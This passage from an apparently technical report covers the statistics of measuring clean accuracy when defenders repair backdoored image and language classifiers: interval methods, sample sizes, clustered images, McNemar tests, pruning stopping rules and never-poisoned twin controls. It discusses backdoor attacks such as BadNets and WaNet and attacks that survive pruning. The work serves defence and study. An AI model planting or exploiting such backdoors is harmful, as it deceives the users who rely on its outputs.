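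For 93 right answers out of 100, the 95% interval is 86.3% to 96.6%. Each limit is 1.96 standard errors from 93%, with the standard error calculated at that limit. The standard error is 3.4 points at 86.3% but only 1.8 points at 96.6%, so the upper limit is closer to 93%. It is smaller at the upper limit because scores vary less by chance when accuracy is near 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many right as the defender observed. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting that many or fewer. When the model gets ten out of ten, the lower limit solves

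*p*¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives *p* = 69.2%. The upper limit is 100%. A defender who has seen ten correct answers and no errors can therefore rule out very little. A model with only 75% accuracy would do the same about 6% of the time.

| Right answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 93 of 100 | 88.0% to 98.0% | 86.3% to 96.6% | 86.1% to 97.1% |
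| 471 of 500 | 92.2% to 96.2% | 91.8% to 95.9% | 91.8% to 96.1% |

The three intervals in the last row, our running example, are nearly the same, but the choice between them can still matter. A defender who accepts a model only if the whole interval is above 92% would accept this one using the normal interval, but not using either of the others.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

The most direct tests of these intervals come from research on language models, where evaluators often have only a few dozen questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated results for models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times.

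With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed answers, also had coverage below its stated level. The Wilson interval did well at all sample sizes, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, updates on the test results, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. For ten right answers out of ten, the Bayesian interval runs from 71.5% to 99.8%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice.

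The 92.5% coverage, compared with the intended 95%, is an average over all accuracies, including many near 50%, where the normal interval works best. Coverage can therefore be lower at high accuracies, and backdoored image classifiers usually classify about 90% or more of clean images correctly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more of this range while developing the evalstats software package. The simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, four of them at 90% or above, with 2,000 simulated sets for each combination of pass rate and set size.

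Arawjo also drew small random subsets from language models' real results on large benchmarks and checked whether the interval from each subset contained the accuracy on the full benchmark. The table shows the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that did.

| Interval and data | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, simulated | 69.1 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Bootstrap, simulated | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
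| Wilson, simulated | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Normal, real | 84.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Wilson, real | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 |

The normal interval contained the true value only 17% of the time in its worst simulated setting, compared with 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson's higher coverage comes with intervals about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. Wilson is a sensible default for a defender, but Clopper-Pearson is better if a contract or regulation requires at least 95% coverage in every case. Arawjo set evalstats to report no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

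Other measures of performance can need far more data than plain accuracy. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for classification and 19 for segmentation (outlining structures in an image). The number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. Measures that average over classes needed more cases than measures that pool all cases. An interval designed for plain accuracy may therefore not work for a defender who reports the average of the class accuracies.

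### How many examples a one-point margin takes

To plan a test, the defender can turn the margin formula around. For a margin *t*, the normal approximation requires

*n* = (1.96 / *t*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *t* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.93, that is about 2,500 images. But *p* is the accuracy that the test is meant to measure. If the true accuracy is 85%, for example because the attack or a repair has damaged the model, 2,500 images give a margin of 1.4 points, and a one-point margin needs about 4,900.

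Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that works for any accuracy and any sample size. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by *t* or more is at most

2 × exp(−2*nt*²)

Setting this to 5% with *t* = 0.01 gives *n* = ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400 images. That is more than seven times the 2,500 from the normal approximation, for two reasons:

- Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, a model with 50% accuracy, where *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 instead of 0.0651. This alone raises the normal approximation's 2,500 images to about 9,600.
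- The exponential is only an upper bound on the probability of a large error. For a model with 50% accuracy, it requires the margin to be 2.72 standard errors wide, where the normal distribution needs 1.96. This nearly doubles 9,600 to 18,400.

Hoeffding's margin is also loose for small sets. With 500 images it is 6.1 points, compared with 2.2 from the normal approximation at 93% accuracy. André and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's interval ignores how much the data vary, and mention the empirical Bernstein inequality as an alternative that uses the observed variance. At 93% accuracy, the usual form of the Bernstein inequality needs about 7,600 images for a one-point margin.

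For a count of right answers, Clopper-Pearson gives the same kind of guarantee as Hoeffding's inequality with far fewer images. If a model gets 2,325 of 2,500 images right, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 91.9% to 94.0%, which extends 1.1 points below the measured 93% and 1.0 above. This interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact probabilities for right-or-wrong scores, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to any scores between 0 and 1. A defender who doesn't know the model's accuracy can plan for the worst case with a little over 9,600 images, instead of the 18,400 that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

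Few defenders in the literature have as many as 2,500 clean images, and those who do usually need them to repair the model. With 500 images, a defender can say only that the running-case model's clean accuracy is somewhere between 92% and 96%.

### Three things the score can estimate

The same score can estimate accuracy on the whole withheld pool, on the part of the pool the defender doesn't have, or on new inputs. The standard error is different for each.

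Suppose the defender's *n* images are a random draw from a pool of *N*. If the defender tested all *N*, the measured accuracy would equal the pool accuracy *q* exactly. The finite-population correction therefore multiplies the ordinary variance by (*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1), which is close to the share of the pool the defender hasn't tested.

The accuracy on the rest of the pool is harder to estimate. If the defender's set has more than its share of easy images, the rest has less than its share, so the gap between the accuracies on the defender's set and the rest is *N* / (*N* − *n*) times the gap between *m* and *q*. In the running case, the model got 4,640 of the 5,000 pool images right, including 471 in the defender's set, so it got 4,169 of the other 4,500 right, or 92.6%. The defender's 94.2% is 1.4 points above the pool accuracy and about 1.6 points above the accuracy on the rest.

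For accuracy on new inputs, the size of the pool doesn't matter, and the variance is the binomial variance from counting correct answers. The last two columns give the standard error, in percentage points, for a defender who has 500 or 2,500 of the 5,000 images.

| Target | Variance | 500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Rest of the pool | *q*(1 − *q*) × (1/*n* + 1/(*N* − *n*)) × *N*/(*N* − 1) | 1.22 | 0.73 |
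| New inputs | *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* | 1.14 | 0.51 |

With a sample of 500 images, the standard errors for the whole pool and for the untested images are similar. But if the sample is half the pool, the standard error for the untested images is twice that for the whole pool, so a defender who uses the finite-population correction to draw conclusions about untested images will be overconfident.

The figures for the whole pool and for new inputs fit the earlier split of the error into *m* − *q* and *q* − *p*. If the pool is itself a random draw from the intended distribution, then averaged over all the pools that chance could have produced, the two variances are

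*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* − 1/*N*) and *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

and they add up to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the running case, the standard errors are 1.08 and 0.36 points, which combine to 1.14. Chance in how someone assembled the pool therefore contributes only about a tenth of the variance. Nearly all the rest comes from the defender having 500 of its images instead of 5,000.

A comparison with a published clean accuracy is like the rest-of-the-pool case, because the researchers' test images are separate from the defender's. If the defender has 500 images and the researchers had a different 10,000, the difference between their two scores for the same 93% model has a standard error of

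√(0.0651 × (1/500 + 1/10,000)) = 1.17 points

A 2-point gap between the published accuracy and the defender's measurement is therefore no reason to suspect that someone has swapped the model.

### Images that resemble each other

All the calculations so far assume independent images. If a defender photographs the same stop sign 30 times, the model will probably get nearly all the pictures right or nearly all of them wrong. The set then contains much less information than its size suggests.

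Suppose the images come in groups of *g*, such as 30 pictures of one sign, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of two images in the same group. A group's number of right answers has *g* variances of *p*(1 − *p*), plus *g*(*g* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*), one for every ordered pair. The variance is therefore 1 + (*g* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent images. The set is as informative as a smaller independent set of

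effective size = *n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0, every image counts in full. With *r* = 1, each group counts as a single image.

The German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has this structure. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) describes its training images as grouped into "tracks" of 30 pictures of the same physical sign, and *CURE-TSR* (2017) also gives 30 images per sign for GTSRB. The test set has 12,630 images, according to *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021). If these also come in groups of 30, they show only 421 different signs.

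The value of *r* depends on the model, and no published measurement for GTSRB appears to exist. But it has a simple meaning. If the model misclassifies one picture of a sign, the chance that it also misclassifies another picture of the same sign is (1 − *p*) + *rp*. For a model with 93% accuracy on the full test set:

| *r* | Chance that a second picture is also wrong | Effective size | Standard error (points) |
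|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 12,630 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 16.3% | 3,238 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 53.5% | 815 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 90.7% | 466 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 100% | 421 | 1.24 |

The pictures in a track differ in size and lighting, so *r* is surely below 1. But a sign that is dirty, bent or partly hidden will be so in all 30 pictures, so *r* could plausibly be well above 0.1, and a value of 0.1 already about doubles the standard error.

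A defender who draws 500 of the 12,630 images at random is less affected, because each image shares its sign with only 1.1 others in the set on average. With *r* = 0.5, the standard error for new signs rises from 1.14 to 1.43 points, because the pool has too few signs to represent all the signs on the road. The score still estimates accuracy on the pool itself as well as it would if the images were unrelated, since they are drawn from that pool at random.

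A defender who collects whole groups does much worse. Suppose a set has 30 pictures of each of 20 signs, and the model gets 558 of the 600 right, or 93%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.0 points. But suppose the model gets one sign wrong in all 30 pictures, another in 12, and the other 18 signs always right. The clustered standard error uses the scores of whole groups:

√(Σ (right answers in the group − *g* × *m*)²) / *n*

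Here *g* × *m* is 27.9. The first sign contributes (0 − 27.9)², the second (18 − 27.9)² and each of the others (30 − 27.9)². The resulting standard error is 5.2 points, about five times the ordinary one, so the 600 images give about as precise an estimate as 25 independent images would.

With so few groups, even the corrected figure is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and found that normal intervals had the wrong coverage on small sets with or without the clustered correction. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every size they tested.

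A defender also needs to know which images show the same sign. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* notes that the GTSRB training set preserves the order of the pictures but the test set does not, so a defender with test images would have to match the signs by eye. When collecting new images, photographing many signs once is better than photographing a few signs many times. Rotated or shifted copies of a picture add even less than repeated photographs of a sign, although they can be useful for training.

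### Direct evidence from backdoored models

No published study appears to have tested backdoored models by repeatedly drawing small clean sets from a held-out pool and comparing the accuracy on each set with the accuracy on the whole pool. Arawjo used this design with subsets of real benchmarks, but on ordinary language models.

Two papers on backdoored image classifiers vary the number of clean images, but neither measures how that number affects the error in a defender's estimate of clean accuracy. Wu and Wang repeated their repairs of CIFAR-10 models over five random runs each with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images, and reported the spread of the results, which reflects how much the repaired models differ from run to run. Their pruning method reduced the attack success rate to below 5% even with 50 images. If the repaired model had a clean accuracy of 93%, a fresh set of 50 images would measure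 it with a standard error of 3.6 points. A set large enough to remove a backdoor can therefore be far too small to measure how much clean accuracy the removal lost.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) used clean images to detect backdoors in classifiers with only two classes. The method estimates an average for each class from the clean images and flags the model if an average exceeds one half. According to the paper, these estimates vary more with fewer images. With just two images per class, the detector caught about 80% of the attacks in a test on 45 models with a backdoor and 45 without, and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean models. Two images per class are enough in this case because the true averages are usually far from one half.

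With simple random draws, the missing experiment would mostly confirm known probabilities. For a fixed model and pool, the number of pool images the model classifies correctly determines how often a random set of 500 will produce each possible score. The experiment would be more informative if it drew the sets as defenders do, for example by picking images that look clean or downloading them from the web, because the formulas for random draws don't cover those cases.

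## Judging an accuracy drop from few examples

If the defender tests the original and repaired models on the same images, a small evaluation set measures the drop in clean accuracy more precisely than the margins of error on the two separate scores suggest. The repaired model is a modified copy of the original and still gives the same answer on most images, so the two scores share much of their sampling error, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

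### Comparing the two models image by image

In the running case, the model classified 471 of the defender's 500 images correctly. Suppose that after repair it classifies 461 correctly. It now gets 18 images wrong that it used to get right, and 8 right that it used to get wrong. The other 474 images were right both times or wrong both times. With *L* for the answers lost and *G* for the answers gained, the measured drop is

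*d* = (*L* − *G*) / *n* = (18 − 8) / 500 = 2.0 points

To find its standard error, score each image 1 if the repair lost it, −1 if the repair gained it and 0 otherwise. The average score is *d*. The average squared score is (*L* + *G*) / *n*, because losses and gains both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

paired standard error = √(((*L* + *G*) / *n* − *d*²) / *n*)

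which here is √((0.052 − 0.0004) / 500), or 1.02 points.

If the defender had instead tested each model on its own 500 images, the two variances would add. For true accuracies of 93% before repair and 91% after it, the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.93 × 0.07 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 500) = 1.71 points

With separate sets, one model may get more of the hard images than the other. In a paired comparison, a blurred photograph that both models misclassify has no effect on the drop. Separate sets would need about 1,420 images each to match the precision of the paired comparison.

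The paired standard error depends on how many answers the repair changed. All four repairs below have the same measured drop of 2.0 points on 500 images. The last column is the p-value of an exact test, which the next part explains.

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Standard error (points) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.031 |
| 18 | 8 | 1.02 | 0.076 |
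| 30 | 20 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

A defender has both models and can count the changed answers, but someone who knows only that the scores were 471 and 461 can't tell these cases apart. The repair might have made as few as 10 correct answers wrong or as many as 39, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.65 points.

Pairing also cancels any bias that affects both models equally. If 3% of the labels are wrong, both scores may be nearly 3 points too low, but the drop between them is almost unaffected. Poisoned images in the evaluation set are an exception, because the repair changes the model's answers on those images. In the earlier example, 25 poisoned images produced a false drop of 4.8 points.

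### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is used to check whether a repair that does no harm on average could plausibly have produced such a lopsided count. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) attributes the test to a 1947 paper by Quinn McNemar and cites a later finding that it is preferable to a test that treats the two accuracies as separate proportions.

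The test uses only the 26 changed answers. If losses and gains were equally likely, the number of gains would behave like the number of heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 8 or fewer heads is 3.8%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives

p = 2 × Σ<sub>k=0..8</sub> C(26, *k*) / 2²⁶ = 0.076

where C(26, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 26. So a repair with no true cost would change the score this unevenly about 8% of the time, given 26 changed answers.

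Even a tiny evaluation set can give a clear result if nearly all the changes go one way. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with two methods and 20 problems. One method gets 8 problems right that the other gets wrong, the reverse happens once, and the methods agree on the other 11. The nine disagreements give p = 0.039.

The test has several versions. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact version for fewer than 25 disagreements, and otherwise compares (|*L* − *G*| − 1)² / (*L* + *G*) with a chi-square distribution. For 18 losses and 8 gains, this gives p = 0.078. Without the −1, which corrects for counts being whole numbers, p is 0.0499. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses the mid-p version because the exact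 test is conservative. This version counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives p = 0.052.

A defender who rejects repairs at p < 0.05 would therefore reject this repair under one version and keep it under the other three. The 95% interval for the drop is more useful. It is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.02, or about 0 to 4 points, so the repair may have lowered accuracy by almost nothing or by twice what the defender measured.

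A p-value above 0.05 isn't evidence that the repair was harmless. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point in comparing two classifiers of gastrointestinal images. It adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is reliably smaller than a tolerance fixed in advance, set at 3 points in that paper. A defender with the same tolerance only needs to rule out a drop of 3 points or more. The measured drop of 2.0 points is one standard error below 3, which gives a one-sided p of 0.16, so the defender can't rule it out. With the same standard error, the measured drop would have to be about 1.3 points or less to do so.

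Small sets also exaggerate the drops that reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) considers two language classifiers whose true accuracies differ by 2 points. With 500 test examples, a typical significant result would show a difference of about 4 points, because smaller differences seldom reach significance. With 2,000 examples, the test would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time, and significant results would exaggerate it by only about 10%.

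### Rules for when to stop a repair

Repair methods rarely use a significance test. Most rely on a fixed limit on lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues prune neurons in order of how little they respond to clean images, checking accuracy as they go. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next respond mainly to the trigger, so removing them weakens the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. After that, pruning removes neurons needed for clean inputs, and accuracy falls. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the chosen layer. A defender can't observe that drop, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

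Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 points reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The speech test set had 1,684 recordings, so a 4-point drop was about 67 recordings, too many to lose by chance. But Liu and colleagues also built an attack in which the same neurons handle clean and triggered inputs. In face recognition, that backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%, so a 4-point rule would have left it intact however many images the defender had.

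Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, halt any defence that lowers clean accuracy by more than 2 points. Their attack can send an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they gave the defences about 12,800 clean images. The pruning rate from earlier work exceeded the accuracy limit, so they reduced the rate to 0.1%, the highest that stayed within the limit. Fine-pruning then reduced the attack success rate only from 80.1% to 73.5% in the version with the fewest poisoned images. They found a roughly linear trade-off, in which a looser limit let some defences weaken the backdoor further. The attack's apparent robustness therefore depends partly on the 2-point limit.

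*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) instead sets a minimum accuracy for each task. It repairs language classifiers by replacing some of the backdoored weights with those of the clean model the attacker started from, then fine-tuning on a small clean set, usually of 64 examples. It adjusts the share of backdoored weights it keeps until accuracy exceeds the minimum. For three collections of film and product reviews, the minimums were 89%, 91% and 93%, about 2 to 3 points below a clean model trained on all the data. For two harder tasks on pairs of sentences, the minimum was 80%, a loss of more than 11 points. Even so, one backdoor still worked 88.7% of the time after repair.

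Pairing doesn't help when the defender sets a fixed minimum accuracy, because only one model is being scored and the ordinary single-model standard error applies. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on each task's validation set. If a defender had only the 64 examples, each would count for 1.6 points, and the standard error at an accuracy near 89% would be 3.9 points, which is more than the tolerance on the review tasks.

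### A stopping rule with ten images

In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested repairs with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. Methods that needed validation data got 10% of these images, except in the smallest setting, where they got one of the two per class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the validation sets therefore contained 10, 10 and 100 images, respectively.

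Their own method assumes that the defender can reconstruct the trigger. In each round, it finds the convolutional filter (a small pattern detector inside the network) that contributes most to errors on triggered images and prunes it by setting its weights to zero. It then measures clean accuracy on the validation images. Pruning ends the first time accuracy falls below a preset minimum, or when the error on triggered images has not improved for several rounds in a row.

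Ten images measure accuracy only in steps of 10 points, so a minimum of 85%, for example, requires at least nine of the ten to be correct. A model with a true accuracy of 93% gets eight or fewer right about 15% of the time, so this minimum could stop a harmless repair at its first check.

The table shows clean accuracy after repair, in percent, for a BadNets model that started at 91.8%. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different clean images.

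| Repair method | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnett and colleagues' pruning | 88.8 ± 2.1 | 90.0 ± 0.5 | 90.9 ± 0.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 79.4 ± 3.9 | 88.0 ± 1.0 | 91.5 ± 0.2 |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.2 ± 1.0 | 85.0 ± 1.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.5 ± 24.3 | 84.2 ± 3.9 | 89.6 ± 0.4 |

These accuracies come from the full test set. With two images per class, fine-pruning lost 12.4 points on average, even though it had validation images. Fine-tuning on so little data may have caused much of this loss, but ten images are too few to detect it reliably. A model with 79% accuracy and one with 88% would each often classify eight or nine of them correctly.

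### How often a 4-point rule gives the wrong answer

Suppose a repair lowers true accuracy by 2 points, and the defender will reject it if the measured drop is more than 4. The probability of rejecting it by chance depends on how many answers the repair changes. The second column below uses the rates from the running case, with 3.6% of answers lost and 1.6% gained. The third is for a more disruptive repair, with 6% lost and 4% gained. The last column shows how often the defender makes the opposite mistake and accepts a repair that lowers true accuracy by 6 points (7.6% lost, 1.6% gained).

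| Images | Rejected, 2-point cost, 5.2% changed | Rejected, 2-point cost, 10% changed | Passed, 6-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 35% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| 500 | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| 2,500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 500 images, a 4-point rule works fairly well for a single check. With 100, it passes nearly a third of the repairs that lower accuracy by 6 points, and with ten it is close to useless.

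A defender who checks accuracy after every pruning step is more likely to see a large drop by chance. Suppose the defender has 100 images, and the repair changes ten answers one after another, each as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the true drop in accuracy is zero. If the defender checks only at the end, the probability of seeing a net loss of five or more answers is 5.5%. If the defender checks after every change, the probability of seeing such a loss at some point is 10.9%.

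The probability doubles because each sequence that reaches a net loss of five and ends above five has an equally likely mirror image. The two sequences match until the loss first reaches five, after which every change is reversed, so the mirror image ends below five. A defender who checks every time stops on these mirror sequences too, while a single check at the end misses them.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm only to a limited extent here because they use the same images and nearly the same model. If the defender drew 100 new images for each of 20 checks, and each check had a 5.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 68%. Real pruning falls between these two cases, since a later step can restore a correct answer that an earlier step lost, or lose one that it gained.

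A false alarm matters most early on, when it can end the repair while the backdoor still works. Early false alarms were unlikely in Liu and colleagues' first experiments because the early steps hardly affected clean accuracy. They are more likely with a method that damages the model a little at every step. Dunnett and colleagues' rule waits several rounds before reacting to a lack of progress against the backdoor, but a single low accuracy score ends pruning.

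### The model the drop is measured from

Even on a full test set, a measured drop in accuracy may have causes other than the removal of a backdoor. Pruning or fine-tuning changes a model whether or not it has a backdoor, and the size of the drop also depends on how well the model was trained beforehand.

In *TARE*, an October 2026 preprint, Xu, Xu and Zhu separate these effects with a control. For each backdoored model, they train a "never-poisoned" twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed, then put both through the same repair. The accuracy the twin loses is the tare, named after the weight of an empty container. The twins' training data included up to ten poisoned images because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. Xu, Xu and Zhu used a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%, and removing the remaining poisoned images changed the tare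 by at most 0.35 points.

The experiment used eleven pairs of CIFAR-10 models trained with different seeds, and the backdoored models were backdoored with BadNets. Among the defenses in the table, NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger and repairs the model only if it finds one. I-BAU trains the model to resist small image changes that cause errors.

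| Repair method | Drop in backdoored model | Drop in twin | 95% interval for twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 0.84 to 1.25 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.10 to 2.51 |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 0.39 to 4.60 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | 2.31 to 3.08 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 3.99 to 7.42 |

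All seven methods lowered the twin's accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, although the twin had no working backdoor to remove. An eighth method, ABL, lowered the twins' accuracy by 33.2 points, and Xu, Xu and Zhu list it separately as a failure. Fine-pruning, SAU and I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's.

Averaged over the seven methods, the backdoored models lost 2.34 points, 0.36 more than their twins. But the twins also started 2.06 points higher, so after repair they were 2.42 points ahead. Xu, Xu and Zhu report both differences and argue that the data are not enough to determine how much of either is due to removing the backdoor.

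The starting accuracy depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 epochs (passes through the data) while gradually reducing the learning rate. For three attacks, including WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the first reduction is set for epoch 100, when training is already over. These models never train at a lower rate, and they end up less accurate. Fine-tuning then makes up some of the missing training, so the "drop" in accuracy is negative and the repair seems to improve the model.

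To test this explanation, Xu, Xu and Zhu swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the twins' accuracy before repair and their average drop from fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, over eleven seeds per row.

| Training recipe | Learning rate | Accuracy before repair | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never reduced (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Gradually reduced | 94.18% | +0.78 |
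| BadNets | Gradually reduced (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never reduced | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign of the accuracy change reversed in both directions and followed the training schedule in 131 of the 132 combinations of seed and repair method. This is strong evidence that the apparent gains came from unfinished training.

Xu, Xu and Zhu read 48 papers proposing defences and found two whose claims of no loss of accuracy depended on the affected attacks. One is the CLIP-guided defence of Xu, Yang and colleagues, which reported a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. When Xu, Xu and Zhu ran its code on a twin, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the original schedule and fell by 0.41 with the corrected one. Rankings of defences against a single attack are mostly unaffected, because every defence starts from the same model. The experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one person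 judged the 48 papers.

A defender who fine-tunes an undertrained model does gain accuracy, but this gain makes a limit on the accuracy drop harder to interpret. The backdoored WaNet model had 90.05% accuracy with the original training schedule and 92.69% with the corrected one. A rule that allows a 2-point drop would accept a repaired model with 88.05% accuracy in the first case but require 90.69% in the second, even though the task and attack are the same.

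### Variation between evaluation sets and between training runs

The paired standard error describes how much the measured drop would vary if the defender tested the same two models on different images. Training the backdoored model again with another seed, or repairing it with different clean images, would produce models with different true drops, and testing on more images doesn't reduce that variation.

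The choice of repair images alone can greatly affect a repaired model's accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues gave each method five different subsets of clean data, and with two images per class, accuracy after plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 24.3 points. A test set of 10,000 images has a standard error of at most 0.5 points, so nearly all of that spread came from real differences between the repaired models. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark of 16 repair methods, used ten random subsets per setting.

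The intervals for the twins reflect variation between complete runs, including training and repair. They imply a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between runs for plain fine-tuning and 3.1 points for Wu and Wang's pruning. Suppose a defender wants to use one drop, measured on 500 images, to predict what the same method would cost in another run. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add. With the paired standard error of 1.0 points from the running case, the total for Wu and Wang's pruning is

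√(3.1² + 1.0²) = 3.3 points

Unlimited test images would reduce this only to 3.1 points. For plain fine-tuning, the total is about 1.0 points, and nearly all of it comes from the choice of images, so more images would help a lot.

Using the same seed for a backdoored model and its twin didn't narrow the intervals in Xu, Xu and Zhu's experiments. The seed fixes the order of the training data, but the two models still end up with different weights. Pairing a model with its own repaired version works much better, because the repaired version keeps most of the original's correct answers and most of its mistakes.

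Which variation matters depends on the decision. A defender choosing whether to keep a particular repaired model needs to know how much accuracy that model lost in the repair, which a paired test on enough clean images can measure. A researcher who claims that a method lowers accuracy by 2 points also needs several training runs. If all the runs use the same test images, as is usual, the spread between their results doesn't show how much the result depends on those images.

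## Using the same examples to repair, tune and evaluate

A paired comparison of the original and repaired models is fair only if the images are new to both. Suppose the defender in the running case fine-tunes the model on the 500 images they also use to evaluate it. The original model got 471 right. After enough passes, the repaired model may get all 500 right. The repair then seems to have raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points, even if it lowered accuracy on new images by 4 points.

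### How reuse raises the score

An image stops being a fair test if the model trained on it, the defender repaired the model with it, or the defender used scores on it to choose between settings.

Image classifiers usually get nearly all their training images right, because they are trained until they do. If the running-case model is right on almost 100% of its training images, a defender who tests it only on those images will overestimate its clean accuracy by about 7 points. If a fifth of the evaluation set comes from the training data, the estimate will be about 1.4 points too high.

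Repair has a similar effect. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on the repair images. Some of the changes help with all images, but others fit only the peculiarities of the repair images. ResNet-18, the network that Wu and Wang mainly used, has 11 million weights, more than enough to memorize 500 labels. Once the model has memorized them, it scores close to 100% on those images whether the repair left it nearly intact or badly damaged.

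Pruning leaves less room for memorizing the clean examples. Wu and Wang's method looks for neurons whose weights, when changed slightly, make the model misclassify clean images. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for each of the network's 4,810 neurons and prunes the neurons whose number is below 0.2. That is still a lot of adjustable numbers to fit to 500 images.

Some methods use the same few images at every step. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) gave the defender one image per class, which is ten images for CIFAR-10. Their method uses these images to reconstruct the trigger, adds the trigger to them to find the neurons that contribute most to the attack, prunes those neurons, and fine-tunes the model on the same images. This leaves no unused image for evaluation. The paper also describes a version for defenders with no data, which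 generates images that the model assigns to a chosen class. A high score on these images would be meaningless, because the method generates them to match the model's own predictions.

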